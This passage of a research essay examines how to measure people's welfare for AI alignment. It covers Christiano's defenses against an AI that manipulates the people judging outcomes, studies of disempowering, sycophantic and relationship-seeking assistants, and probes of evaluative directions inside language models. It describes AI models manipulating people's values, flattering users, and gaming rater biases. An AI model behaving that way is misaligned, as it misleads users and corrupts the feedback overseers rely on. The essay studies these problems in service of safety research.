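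The other two defenses come from Christiano and colleagues, who illustrate the danger with an example. A brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible makes a ten-second ad. Someone watches it, and five years later she concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that judges outcomes by what she concludes after long reflection will count this as an excellent result and have no reason to warn her about the ad.

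Asking the AI whether the ad is manipulative may not work, because people may be unable to understand how the ad affects its viewers. If the viewer checked on herself a day later, as in the delegation procedure, she would see that she was fed and unhurt, but not that the ad had started to change her values.

One of their suggestions, made about an AI that might manipulate people into being easily pleased, is to have someone *outside* an outcome evaluate it. In the ad example, a version of the viewer from a future in which she never saw the ad would judge the future full of paperclips, and would presumably be unimpressed. However much the marketer delights the people inside that future, their delight doesn't affect the score. Similarly, an Ada who had spent the year with the first carer could judge a year with the second, and her expectations would still be intact.

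This removes the incentive to manipulate the people whose lives are being judged. But the outside judge learns about the other future by questioning the AI, so the defense works only if the AI answers honestly. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world she is judging. An Ada who had never joined the choir would give the choir afternoons a 3, and would be wrong about how they were for the woman singing. This defense seems better suited to stopping an AI from gaming its target than to measuring how well anyone's life is going.

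Their other suggestion is to average the person's judgments across alternatives she had no reason to choose between. Before she watched anything, the viewer didn't care which of a thousand ads she saw. If 999 of them would lead her to rate the paperclip future a 2 and one would lead her to rate it a 10, the average is 2.008, and the AI should not pursue that future. Nobody has to understand how the ad works or even know that it was manipulative. The method relies on subtle manipulation being rare, and it is rare because an ad has this effect only if someone has chosen it with great care.

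The method works much less well against common pressures. If every carer in town tells old people not to expect much, Ada's expectations fall in nearly all her possible futures, and so does the average. The method can also discard a rare insight, because the unusual conclusion is sometimes the sane one, as with the slightly altered air. Ada might not care which novel she borrows from the library, but one in a thousand might make her realize that she wants to be reconciled with her sister, and from outside that novel looks just like the ad.

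Christiano and colleagues are also unsure whether the AI could do the calculation, because it would have to work out what people would conclude in futures that never happen, including those in which the marketer made a different choice. Averaging is their current best guess, and they say that making it precise would raise many complications.

### What people rate highly, and what happens next

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs become less accurate, her value judgments stop reflecting her own values, or her actions stop fitting those values. They could rarely see whether this had happened, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment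 more likely. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that a government agency is following him, declare a user's partner toxic, or write every message a user sends to someone he is dating.

A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type.

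To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up with the average for the whole sample:

| What was at risk | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
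| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the last column are partly built into the method, which weakens them as evidence that people's opinions change once they live with the consequences. Regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to the conversation to say that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Someone who regretted a message and never came back would not appear in the column. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no value judgments that had demonstrably been distorted, so the row for value judgments depends on the rated conversations alone.

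Beliefs are the exception, which is worrying. Users who adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it, sometimes by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators, mostly kept believing it and rated the conversations well. Bob's case has the same structure. Waiting for people's later judgment will catch the mistakes they come to recognize, but the more thoroughly a conversation has changed someone's beliefs, the less likely they are to complain.

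These ratings also come from conversations that differ in many ways, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. People who share their conversations with Anthropic may be unusual, and users of other assistants may behave differently. The ratings don't show that training on approval must make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues took a model that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This hardly raised or lowered the share of disempowering answers.

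### A month with a friendly machine

Experiments can show more about causes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while the least was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to either personal or political topics.

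Participants' mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale with the friendlier versions than with the colder ones. They never found the friendlier versions more helpful, but they did find them 11 points more engaging in the first session. By the twentieth session, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health, give or take 0.05, and 0.04 on social health, give or take about 0.06. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed politics.

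So people's approval on the day was a poor guide to the result after a month. But both measures are self-reports, as in the cold-water experiment, and a hedonist could fairly argue that a better mood every weekday is worth something in itself, even if it has no lasting effect. The trial also compares one AI with another. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once, and people who had discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than this group. That suggests a missed benefit more than a harm, although assignment to the two studies wasn't random.

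The trial also gives evidence that an AI can change what people want. Participants with the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and, by the end of the month, a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future (by about 6 points out of 100). A single conversation had no such effect a month later. About 23% of participants came to like the AI less but feel sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one. An AI whose goal was to satisfy people's desire for its company could therefore partly create that desire.

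More reassuringly, participants liked moderate friendliness best, liked the most intense version less, and gradually warmed to the colder versions. Developers who tested their models over a month might therefore find less reason to make them gushing than developers who asked for a rating after one conversation.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery can affect people who never use the AI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models' answers with people's and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. In one example from the study, reported by the news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave a bag of trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human answer was that the missing cans meant visitors should take their trash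 home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. Participants still trusted the flattering versions more and preferred them, so a company that chose between models by asking these users would choose the one that had made them less willing to repair the conflict.

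These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized or how the relationship was a year later. They also concern a different property from the one in the trial of the friendly machine. If Ada's daughter quarrels with her brother and a chatbot tells her she was right, she may feel better, and perhaps be better off, while her brother goes without an apology he is owed. Her approval could then be a reasonable measure of her own welfare but a bad measure of whether the advice was good.

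What people enjoy about AI is not always bad for them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to either a wellbeing app with a chatbot or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings (by about a third of a standard deviation), a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. Many participants also described the app favorably, so in this trial approval coincided with better reported wellbeing.

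The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and those with the app may have reported improvements because they expected them. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Still, the difference from the British trial is plausible, because the app keeps suggesting things to do away from it, such as paying somebody a compliment or going for a walk, while the friendly chatbot mainly offered companionship.

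Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one mode designed and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. To avoid paternalism, they would make the mode opt-in and let users choose between an assistant that obeys, one that thinks along with them and one that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and users could always overrule it. This is a sensible answer to the objection that developers would impose their own idea of a good life, though it offers little to people like the contented conspiracy theorists, who would see no reason to opt in.

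Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring success by delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. These are harder to fake than a thumbs up, but an AI could improve both measures by persuading people to aim lower. If Ada expects only a 2, for example, she has little to regret. Her care agency would do better to both count her calls and outings and ask how satisfied she is, and to look into any carer whose satisfaction scores rise while the calls and outings fall.

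## Welfare as a hidden variable behind human responses

Ada's care agency could collect her own ratings of her afternoons, her daughter's ratings, the number of calls and outings, and records of how well she eats and sleeps. None of these measures is her welfare, but if they rise and fall together, one unobserved quantity may explain them all. Statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable*. Doctors reason in a similar way when they infer an infection from a fever, a rash and a blood count.

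An AI trained to predict human behavior might learn such a variable without being explicitly trained to. A compact variable for what a person values, or for how well she is doing, would make it easier to predict much of what she says, buys, complains about and returns to. In the early essay *Alignment By Default*, the AI researcher John Wentworth asks whether human values are a *natural abstraction*, a summary that many different systems would use because it carries the information relevant to distant events. If welfare is also a natural abstraction, the direct translator would have a variable to translate when we asked how Ada's afternoon went.

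### Two conditions for a shared concept

Even if two systems predict the same things, they may do it with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when we can guarantee that one system's variable corresponds to something in the other. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the observations and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. A *natural latent* meets two conditions:

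- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, the observations are independent of one another, so $P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy*: we can recover $\Lambda$ from any one of the observations, so $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$ for every $i$.

In practice, redundancy means that we can recover the variable from any sufficiently large part of the evidence. For example, any fair-sized region of a container of gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region teaches us almost nothing more about those in a distant region. Similarly, a single roll of a die of unknown bias reveals very little about the bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate of it. So do the first 500 and the last 500, which we can treat as two large observations.

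The main theorem is easiest to see with two observations. If $\Lambda$ mediates between them, any information they share must pass through $\Lambda$. If each observation alone determines some other variable $\Lambda'$, they share that information, so $\Lambda$ must determine $\Lambda'$. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that when two systems make the same predictions and each has variables that explain the dependence between the observations, a system's variable is guaranteed to translate only if it is a natural latent. The results are robust to small errors. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two rounds of 1,000 flips, the same side will usually come up more often in both rounds. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines which side came up more often, with about 0.12 bits of uncertainty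 remaining.

We could split a month of Ada's records into odd and even days. Her liking for company is roughly a natural latent if both halves give the same estimate of it and, once we know it, neither half helps us predict the other. Her welfare on one particular Tuesday is a weaker candidate, because it leaves far fewer traces and each may reflect it poorly. Natural latents don't always exist. When one does, the theorem guarantees that two systems can share it, but not that it is welfare.

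### Values seen through a screen

Wentworth and Lorell had already treated an individual's values as a hidden variable in two essays from 2024. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* starts from the ordinary experience of wanting something, getting it and finding it disappointing. People who then say they *thought* they wanted it are treating their values as something they can be wrong about. The essay proposes that people learn about their values from the brain's reward signals, much as they learn about anything else from evidence.

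In its main example, someone enjoys a dish called escamoles and then hears that it is made of ant larvae. He feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. On reflection, he attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects in the mouth, decides it is weak evidence of what he values, and regains some of his good opinion of the dish.

According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, such evidence is evidence of a person's values, which are whatever consistent valuation gives the shortest good description of her reward signals. The paper compares values to a squirgle, a strange object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still notice a scratch on the squirgle and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that we can describe the images more briefly as pictures of one object. Similarly, we could replace a list of Ada's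 reactions to 200 afternoons with the statement that she likes company and street life and hates being hurried, and lose very little.

The account comes with tests for three situations that are easy to confuse:

| | On the screen | In a person's reward signals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values changed | One squirgle earlier, a different one later | The earlier and later signals fit two valuations better than one | Growing older, having children |
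| Her beliefs about her values changed | The viewer notices a patch that was always there | One valuation fits throughout, but she had misjudged it | She thought she wanted power, but would always have balked at trampling on people |
| The signal is corrupted | Half the screen turns blue | A familiar kind of fault explains the odd signals | A drug rush |

This is a form of response-dependence, since reward signals are responses and nothing beyond them makes the valuation correct. A single response can still be misleading because it fits badly with the others, as with color on Pettit's account. This seems to allow for error without requiring us to imagine a fully informed Ada. But this is an account of what Ada values, which may not be what is good for her.

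This view also depends on an empirical claim. The essay concedes that if no consistent valuation summarizes a person's rewards well, a skeptic is right to deny that the person has values in this sense. *What is the alignment problem*, a later essay by Wentworth, compares this with a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. His goal makes no sense if the hens peck one another in circles, because then no hen is third.

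One of two difficult cases that readers raised concerns rats, which dislike very salty food until they are deprived of salt, and then like it. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued a stable body chemistry all along. The reply was to prefer the shorter description. This is consistent, but which description is shorter can depend on what the describer already knows. Someone who already has a good model of body chemistry needs to add very little to it to describe the rats' reactions.

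Another reader imagined losing all reward signals and receiving a device to program new ones. Most people would probably use it to restore what they remember caring about, which suggests that their values were not the signals themselves. The reply was that this is like restoring a wiped database from a backup, since the database is still the normal source of the information. That answer is reasonable for a rare accident, but the reader pointed out that people already do something similar when they try to make the things they value more rewarding.

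### Which signals are faults?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the test for corrupted signals. He pointed out that some people say a drug is wonderful and don't regard it as tampering with their rewards. He thinks a person treats the craving as her own if the idea of *myself taking the drug* appeals to her, and as an intrusion if it doesn't. He describes a man whose allergy pill makes him tired. The man at first resents the tiredness as an outside force, but at some point he adopts it as his own, gives up on his work and wants to go to bed.

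The reply was that a brain's model of the world includes a model of the self, so it can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it. This accommodates Byrnes's cases but doesn't really answer him, because we would still have to decide which of the two values to treat as a fault. Suppose Ada starts taking an antidepressant and feels more cheerful in the afternoons. She might think that the pill is making her cheerful for no reason, or that she finally feels like herself again. Her reward signals could be the same in both cases.

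Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* resumed the argument in November 2025. He says a person's values are roughly the things she yearns for when she imagines them, while "goodness" is the messages people spread about what others should value. Byrnes answered that people absorb many of these messages so thoroughly that they yearn for what they are told to value, as when a twelve-year-old adores the clothes that older teenagers wear. Wentworth agreed that the yearning is part of the twelve-year-old's values if the clothes themselves excite her, and not just the hope of being liked.

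A commenter then compared a heroin addict who hates his craving with a gay man who is ashamed of his attraction to men. Both feel a strong yearning, and the people around them disapprove. Wentworth's account seems to treat them alike, but most of us think the cases are very different. The commenter explained the difference by saying that the addict is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man is mistaken. This seems plausible, but then we need to know what makes someone mistaken about what he wants to want, and that leads back to informed judgment.

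Wentworth's replies make the boundary less clear. He says people can already overwrite their values with drugs like heroin. They usually want to avoid this beforehand, but once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from their own point of view, for them to undo it. A drug rush is thus a faulty signal, while a lasting addiction apparently brings new values. The two claims are compatible if the difference is how long the change lasts. But then the second carer's remarks would at first interfere with Ada's values and, after enough weeks, become a source of them.

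*Don't use the phrase "human values"* argues that the phrase hides whose values are meant, whether they are people's current values or those they would have after reflection, and whether the speaker is describing or recommending them. In *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, Wentworth defends the phrase as a placeholder for something nobody yet understands, and grants that Byrnes has given fairly compelling reasons to think Wentworth's own account is not quite right. A placeholder does little harm in a discussion among researchers, but it would do more if engineers searched a model for "human values" and trusted whatever they found.

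By 2026, some people thought that models had already found something of the kind. In *Dialogue*, the researcher davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped a natural abstraction of goodness, although they don't reliably act on it. His interlocutor denies that anyone has discovered such an abstraction and points out that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. If the answers that matter vary in this way, they fail the redundancy condition, because different parts of the evidence point to different values of the hidden variable. Davidad blames adversarial instructions for some of the bad behavior. But his confidence rests partly on long conversations with the models, and he admits that this would have made him suspicious a few years earlier.

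### Three raters and a compliment

Even a variable that meets both conditions may be the wrong one. Suppose three people rate an assistant's replies by how much good they will do the user. All three overrate flattering replies by 2 points. Each also makes small individual errors, which the table leaves out.

| Reply | Flattering? | Benefit to the user | Score from each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 4 | 4 |
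| B | No | 7 | 7 |
| C | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| D | Yes | 6 | 8 |

If $W$ is the benefit, $F$ is 1 for flattering replies and 0 for others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is rater $i$'s slip, the scores are

$$J_i = W + 2F + \varepsilon_i$$

The variable that best explains the raters' agreement is $W + 2F$. We can estimate it from any one rater's score, and once we know it, one rater's score doesn't help us predict another's. It is therefore roughly a natural latent over the scores. $W$ is not, because a score of 6 could come from an honest reply worth 6 or a flattering one worth 4. Two AIs that both learned $W + 2F$ would agree perfectly, and both would prefer D to B.

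Adding raters doesn't remove the effect of flattery. If slips have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging three raters reduces it to about 0.6 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.1, but the 2 points for flattery remain. A comment on *Advanced intro to AI alignment 2 what values may an AI learn* points to the reason. Natural abstractions, if they exist, reflect structure in the environment, whereas a component trained on reward learns to model the reward. A large model might well contain $W$, but it would probably also contain a variable for what people say about $W$, which would fit the ratings better.

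So far we have assumed that the benefit column is correct. Someone could reply that people enjoy compliments, that flattery benefits them by exactly 2 points, and that the raters were right. On this view, C is worth 6 and D is worth 8. Both interpretations imply the same scores for every reply and every rater, so no analysis of these scores can show which is correct.

Researchers who combine the scores of AI judges have the same problem. *CARE* (2026) models the scores as the result of true quality and other hidden influences that the judges share, but must still identify which hidden variable is quality. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tests whether reference measurements that don't share an error can reveal it. With 500 items, the test flagged one fairly strong shared error 6% of the time, no more often than when there was no shared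 error. This rose to 16% with 2,000 items and 99% with 10,000.

Another approach is to change the replies. *VoirDire* (2026) shows that agreement alone can't separate what judges should be measuring from irrelevant features that sway them, and compares each item with a rewritten version. If we remove the compliments from C and keep the advice, its score falls from 6 to 4, so the compliments added 2 points to the raters' score. But to conclude that those points were a mistake, we have to assume that the rewrite left the correct score unchanged, which anyone who thinks compliments do people good will deny.

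### Changing what the raters know

We can learn more by changing what the raters know. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting an evaluator's feedback using what she believes the AI did. Perhaps our raters took praise as a sign that the assistant had checked the user's work carefully. If so, the extra 2 points should disappear once they learn that the assistant praises everyone. If they think praise itself does users good, the points should remain.

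| What the raters know | Extra points if they misread the praise | Extra points if they think praise does good |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reply | 2 | 2 |
| That the assistant praises everyone | 0 | 2 |
| That it praises everyone, and that users enjoyed it | 0, or a little more | 2 |

The two interpretations now have different consequences, which we could test in an experiment. Suppose the extra points fall from 2 to 0.5 when the raters learn that the praise is automatic. The lost 1.5 points may have come from a false belief, but telling the raters may also make them disapprove of the reply. They may then mark it down because the praise took no effort, and forget that users liked it.

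We could ask the users too. Suppose that, on learning that everyone gets the same compliments, they feel foolish and take a point *off* the flattering replies. If $\beta$ is the number of points that flattery adds and $c$ the conditions under which people judge, we can write the average score as

$$J(c) = W + \beta(c)\,F$$

and we now have three values of $\beta$: 2 for uninformed raters, 0.5 for informed raters and −1 for informed users. D is worth 8, 6.5 or 5 accordingly, and beats B's 7 only in the first case. C has the same advice as A, but is better than A on the first two values and worse on the third.

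With enough ratings we could estimate each $\beta(c)$ as precisely as we liked, but we would still have to choose the favorable conditions, $c^*$. A hedonist would ask how the users felt when they read the compliments, before anyone told them the truth, and might accept none of the three figures. Someone who thinks welfare depends on informed desire would give more weight to the users who know the truth, but would have to separate what those users want from their embarrassment at having been fooled. Researchers who look for welfare inside a trained model will have to make the same choice before they can tell whether they have found it.

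## Separating evaluation from predicted approval inside language models

Suppose a language model reads a full account of one of Ada's afternoons, along with the log her daughter will see. The model may contain information about how the afternoon went for Ada, how her daughter will rate it, or both. If we ask the model whether Ada had a good day, a "yes" could be based on either kind of information. This is the same problem as the two reporters, with the afternoon in place of the diamond. Researchers have begun to look for answers inside the model.

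### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and we can think of each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that sorts these points. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses probes that compute

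$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights fitted to labeled examples, and $b$ is an offset. A positive score puts the text in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. The weights also define a *direction* in the space. Moving a point along this direction raises its score, while moving it at right angles to the direction changes nothing. There is an even simpler way to find a direction, which is to average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other.

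Researchers often measure a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. *Steering* adds a direction to them, and *ablation* removes the part of them that lies along it. If we ablate a supposed direction for Ada's welfare and every answer about Ada stays the same, the model probably used something else to produce those answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two kinds of direction in one model. Fitted weights were better at detecting deception and the difference between averages was better at steering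 it, but for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users, or flattery) the reverse was true. So the direction that detects something best need not be the one that most affects what the model does.

### Four afternoons

The obvious way to find a welfare direction is to collect descriptions of good and bad afternoons and fit a probe. The trouble is that people mostly approve of good afternoons and disapprove of bad ones. Let $W$ be 1 if the afternoon was good for Ada and −1 if it was bad, and let $A$ be 1 if her daughter would approve after reading the log and −1 if she wouldn't. Suppose the model represents both, and the probe's score is

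$$\text{score} = \alpha W + \beta A$$

If $W$ and $A$ agree in every training example, the score is $(\alpha+\beta)W$, and any probe with $\alpha+\beta>0$ gets every training example right. On examples where they disagree, the score is $(\alpha-\beta)W$, which is right only if the probe gives more weight to welfare than to approval. The last three columns of the table show the scores of three such probes.

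| Afternoon | Good for Ada? | Daughter approves? | Welfare only | Approval only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada enjoys a call from her friend, and the carer logs it | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada has toothache until supper, and the carer logs it | No | No | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ada is hungry and miserable because the carer poured the soup away, but the carer logs a good lunch | No | Yes | −1 | 1 | 0 |
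| Ada has a wonderful time watching the roadworks in the drizzle, but the carer logs only that she got wet | Yes | No | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three probes are 100% accurate on the first two afternoons, and adding more afternoons of those two kinds would not separate them, so we need afternoons like the last two. We also need several kinds of disagreement, so that we can train on some and test on others. Otherwise the probe might learn only that false logs go with bad afternoons. The welfare labels can't simply be people's ratings, because a bias shared by all the raters would also bias the labels.

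Theories of wellbeing disagree about what belongs in the column for what is good for Ada, so the table uses afternoons on which they mostly agree. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that being hungry and miserable did Ada good. Once a direction has passed on these cases, researchers could test it on a disputed one, such as the afternoon when Ada felt fine but missed her friend's call. A low score would suggest that the direction tracks more than feelings, but it would not show that hedonism is false.

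### When approval makes the afternoon good

The test needs to change if welfare itself consists in a judgment, as on Dorsey's theory. The direction that represents Ada's informed judgment would then be the welfare direction, so researchers should vary what she approves of now independently of what she would approve of if she knew more.

Ada approves of the afternoon with the missed call, but she wouldn't if she knew about the call. In the opposite case, she is cross with the carer for throwing away her favorite cake, but would be glad if she knew it was moldy. The test also needs facts that wouldn't change her judgment, such as which pipe the road crew was mending. Without them, a probe might learn to detect that somebody has been told something rather than detect a better judgment.

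The informed judgment also has to come from the right person. Ada's daughter could know everything about the afternoon in the drizzle and still prefer her mother to stay dry.

When a property depends on collective acceptance, even uninformed approval can be the right thing to look for. A model that correctly predicts whether the town accepts the 70–30 split is also right about whether the split is the town's norm, but it may be wrong about whether the split is fair.

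### Moral value in grammar and price ratings

The clearest crossed experiment so far concerns other kinds of value. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very bad to very good, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication and donating a kidney to a stranger. They made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. Another 68 sentences kept the acts but varied the price of an irrelevant background object, such as a nurse's watch.

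People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. For the language model Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

The price ratings were worse. Qwen's correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the acts, but at only 0.24 with the objects' retail prices. The human comparison figure is again 0.05, but here it is the correlation between people's moral ratings and retail prices. Nobody asked people to guess the prices, so we don't know whether a kidney donation would also make them overvalue a watch.

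Moral judgments affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but not the reverse. Qwen's moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97) and were unaffected by grammar or price. Some commercial models' grammar ratings were less affected by morality than Qwen's, but their price ratings were not. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with people's moral ratings, while its price ratings had a correlation of 0.46.

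Cho and colleagues then interfered with the moral direction to see whether it was causing the errors. Removing it once did not give reliable results in their checks, so they subtracted it twice:

$$x' = x - 2\,(x\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the moral direction scaled to length one. The formula reverses the activation's component along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and the actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Making the change in the middle layers also moved grammar ratings closer to people's. The model's moral ratings became less accurate, as one would expect.

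This is decent evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments. However, 0.55 is the best result from many layers, and the effect on grammar varied between them. Reversing a signal is also cruder than removing it, because it gives the model a false moral signal instead of none.

A similar leak could easily affect a model's judgments of welfare. If the model gives Ada's afternoon a lower score when the carer lies about the call, the reason may be that Ada lost a conversation or that lying is wrong. One could check by comparing that score with the score for an afternoon when a fault on the line cut the friend off. Ada loses the same conversation in both cases, so on most theories of welfare the scores should be the same.

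### Losing a raffle

*Value Entanglement* reports that models conflate different kinds of good, possibly because they use the same internal parts to judge all of them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this possibility in 14 open models with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ by about a word, and one is better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child, and in an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the use of evidence, and 40 are about things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked all the pairs.

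They studied *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Using an older set of moral phrases, they had picked ten heads in each model whose output changed the model's verdict when copied from the better phrase to the worse one. These heads did not account for a larger share of the total effect in the new moral pairs than in pairs about etiquette or prudence, as they should if they are specialized for morality. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 when that word was missing.

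The models do rely on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, for both moral and other norms. When Liga and colleagues made the same change on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

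They then added 58 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. When the word "morally" was left out, the ten heads' share of the effect was the same for these pairs as for judgments of conduct, and 1.22 times their share for pairs about things. This part of the study was exploratory, and language models rather than people checked the added pairs.

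This is probably the closest of the results on evaluation to a result about welfare. But winning a raffle is good for the winner, people would say so, and "winning" is a cheerful word, so the heads could be responding to any of these. A better pair for our purpose would include someone who misses a flight that later crashes, because missing the flight sounds like bad luck but saves her life.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes to distinguish neutral sentences from sentences about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something, but he notes that it could be general emotional charge. His findings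 and those of Liga and colleagues could both be right, although they seem at first to disagree, because his probes detect whether a sentence is *about* morality, while Liga and colleagues studied what makes a model call one thing better than another.

### Good for whom?

Even a clean direction for "good" might not be about the person whose welfare is in question. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They scored each task from these choices and trained a probe to predict the scores. By adding the probe's direction to the model's activations on one task's text and subtracting it on the other's, they could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

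They call a representation *evaluative* if it concerns how favorable something is to the model in its current context, and *descriptive* if it concerns a property such as being cold. To tell these apart, they instructed the model to play an evil character. The probe had scored benign tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones, but under this instruction it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A second probe, fitted to a separate program that only encodes the text, did not show this reversal. This suggests the first probe detected more than the content of the conversation.

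It is good evidence of an evaluative representation, but not of a representation of welfare. How well Ada's afternoon went doesn't depend on which character describes it. A direction for her welfare should therefore give the same score whether the model is playing a kind nurse or a villain, even though the villain would be pleased if she fared badly. Researchers could add this check to the crossed test with little extra work.

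### Wrong here, or believed to be wrong here?

The contrast between a judgment and a prediction of other people's judgments also appears in studies of morality across countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys, using sentences of the form "In this country, gambling is wrong" and "People in this country believe gambling is wrong". *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses the same two forms.

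Comparing the model's answers to the two forms would be a simple version of the crossed test. But Mohammadi and colleagues report one correlation for each model and survey (e.g. 0.44 and 0.57 for a Gemma model), and *EvalMORAAL* merges both forms into a single score. Because the surveys record what people believe, the correlations measure how well a model predicts opinion, not whether it distinguishes opinion from anything else.

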